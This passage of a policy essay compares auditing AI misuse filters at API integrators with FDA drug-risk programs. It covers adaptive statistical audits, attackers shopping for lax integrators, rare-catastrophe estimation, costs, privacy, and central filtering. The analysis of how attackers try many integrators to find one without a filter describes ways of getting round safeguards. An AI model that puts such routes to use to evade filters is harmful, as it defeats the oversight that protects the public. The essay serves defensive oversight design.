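Auditors will also want to investigate integrators that look suspicious, as seed companies did with farmers who had bought too little ordinary seed. But standard statistical tests become unreliable when an auditor chooses the next case after seeing the last result.

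*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that remain valid in this situation. The auditor in effect bets against a claim, and a large enough win is evidence that the claim is false.

Suppose the provider claims that the filter works for at least 95% of the integrators in every sizable group, such as companion apps or coding tools. The auditor suspects that in some group the rate is only 85%. The auditor starts with a score of 1, chooses a group, tests a random integrator from it, and multiplies the score as follows:

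- after a failure, by 3 (0.15 ÷ 0.05)
- after a pass, by about 0.89 (0.85 ÷ 0.95)

The auditor rejects the claim if the score ever reaches 20. If the claim is true, the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%, however the auditor chose the groups and whenever the audit stopped. Four failures and 12 passes bring the score to about 21, so 16 audits could be enough to reject the claim.

Passing such an audit proves much less. Zhou and colleagues warned against concluding that a system is reliable everywhere just because a weak auditor found no problems. A clean result is evidence about all groups only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found a group where the system was unreliable, had there been one.

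### Where the drug analogy fails

Most patients do not search for the least strict doctor or pharmacy. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, analyzed 146.1 million US opioid prescriptions from 2008 and estimated that 0.7% of purchasers were probably "doctor shoppers." These purchasers averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers and bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions.

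*Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, a study from Quebec, found a higher rate, with 7.8% of patients having at least one episode within a year, though more than half of those patients had only one. A REMS can still achieve much of its purpose if most doctors comply, because most patients stay with the doctor they have. With AI misuse, the people who search for a lax integrator are the ones the safeguard is meant to stop, so the weakest integrators matter far more.

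Doctors and integrators also have different professional duties. The AI Now Institute pointed out that the FDA's system relies partly on doctors, who must act in their patients' interest, and that AI lacks similar obligations. The FDA's advisers could reasonably expect many doctors to keep ordering blood tests after the clozapine program ended, but there is less reason to expect an integrator to keep an unpopular filter once nobody checks.

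*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that central deployment lets developers track how people use a model. This gives AI providers a large advantage over drug makers, which cannot watch patients take their pills. Most of this test design would fail if integrators ran downloaded weights, though auditors could still test the products they found.

Software also changes much faster than medical practice. FDA took more than a year to review one opioid assessment, and an AI product might get 50 updates in that time. Suppose that each week, updates break the filter at 0.5% of integrators without anyone noticing. After six months without checks, the filter will be broken at about 12% of them (1 − 0.995²⁶). With weekly checks and prompt repairs, the figure stays around 0.5%. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls for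 continual testing because both AI systems and attacks on them keep changing.

The most serious difference is that catastrophic misuse is too rare for evaluators to estimate its rate by counting cases. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, three years without one are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as one a year. Supporting a limit of one per decade would take about 30 years without an event.

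FDA has a milder version of this problem with drugs for rare diseases, where there are too few patients to show whether a program reduces harm. It suggests looking for more data from medical practice or new studies. There may be no such data for an AI catastrophe, so an absence of disasters should not count as a reassuring result in FDA's four-way comparison. The provider has to rely on test results and an estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

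### Cost, privacy and small developers

The audits need not be very expensive. If each takes two hours of work at $100 an hour, a round of 300 costs $60,000. A large provider could easily afford four rounds a year, though business software that requires a sales call and a contract would cost more to test.

False alarms may be a bigger burden than the audits. If integrators handle 10 million requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it stops 50,000 harmless requests a day. The FDA asks drug companies to measure burden and patients' access as well as compliance. An AI provider should similarly track wrongly blocked requests and integrators that leave because of the filter, because otherwise a filter that blocks nearly everything could look excellent.

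The unannounced tests raise fewer privacy concerns because auditors use their own accounts and never see a customer's messages. The provider can also compare filter checks with model requests without reading either. The baseline study is more intrusive because people review some real requests. The provider could limit the intrusion by using a small sample, removing names and account numbers, and deleting the text afterward.

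Abuse reports raise a harder privacy problem, because they identify a suspect who may be innocent. Integrators could refer to the suspect by a code and keep the name to themselves, but someone still has to decide whether to ban the user. Users should be able to appeal, and the provider should measure how often appeals succeed. A test that rewarded integrators only for reporting more would encourage false accusations.

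Small developers have the strongest objection, because a two-person company cannot run a compliance department. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that high compliance costs could favor large companies and suggested lighter requirements for small firms with fewer users.

Exempting small integrators makes sense for paperwork but not for the filter. If the provider exempted its 1,600 small integrators, 80% of its integrators could go without a filter, and an attacker would usually find an unfiltered one on the first try. The provider could instead give small integrators the filter free, with a working setup so they don't have to build their own.

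The penalties should also be moderate enough that the provider is willing to use them. After a first failure, the provider could allow a week for repairs, test again, and stop the integrator from adding users until it passes. US bank regulators use a similar limit when a bank cannot supervise its fintech partners.

### Moving the filter to the provider

In the invented case, the filter already runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can run it on every API request instead of requiring proof of a completed check before the model answers. iPLEDGE requires such proof, in the form of an authorization number that a pharmacist needs before dispensing isotretinoin, because the manufacturer can't perform the pregnancy test.

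A central filter would change little for ordinary users, since only about 0.5% of traffic was unprotected. But it would stop an attacker who tries 20 integrators from finding an unprotected one, which would otherwise happen about two times in three. A central filter could therefore miss somewhat more misuse than a well-run local one and still be the better choice against attackers who try many integrators.

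A weakness in a centralized filter would affect every application at once, and a single setting may suit neither a children's toy nor a security firm. Integrators could add stricter filters of their own, but those that need a looser setting would have to apply for it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* supports using several safeguards together, because each has flaws.

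A provider's central filter does not cover models run from downloaded weights, and integrators would still have to handle tasks that depend on knowing the user, such as age checks and abuse reports. The auditor could therefore spend less time on marker requests and more on staged abuse.
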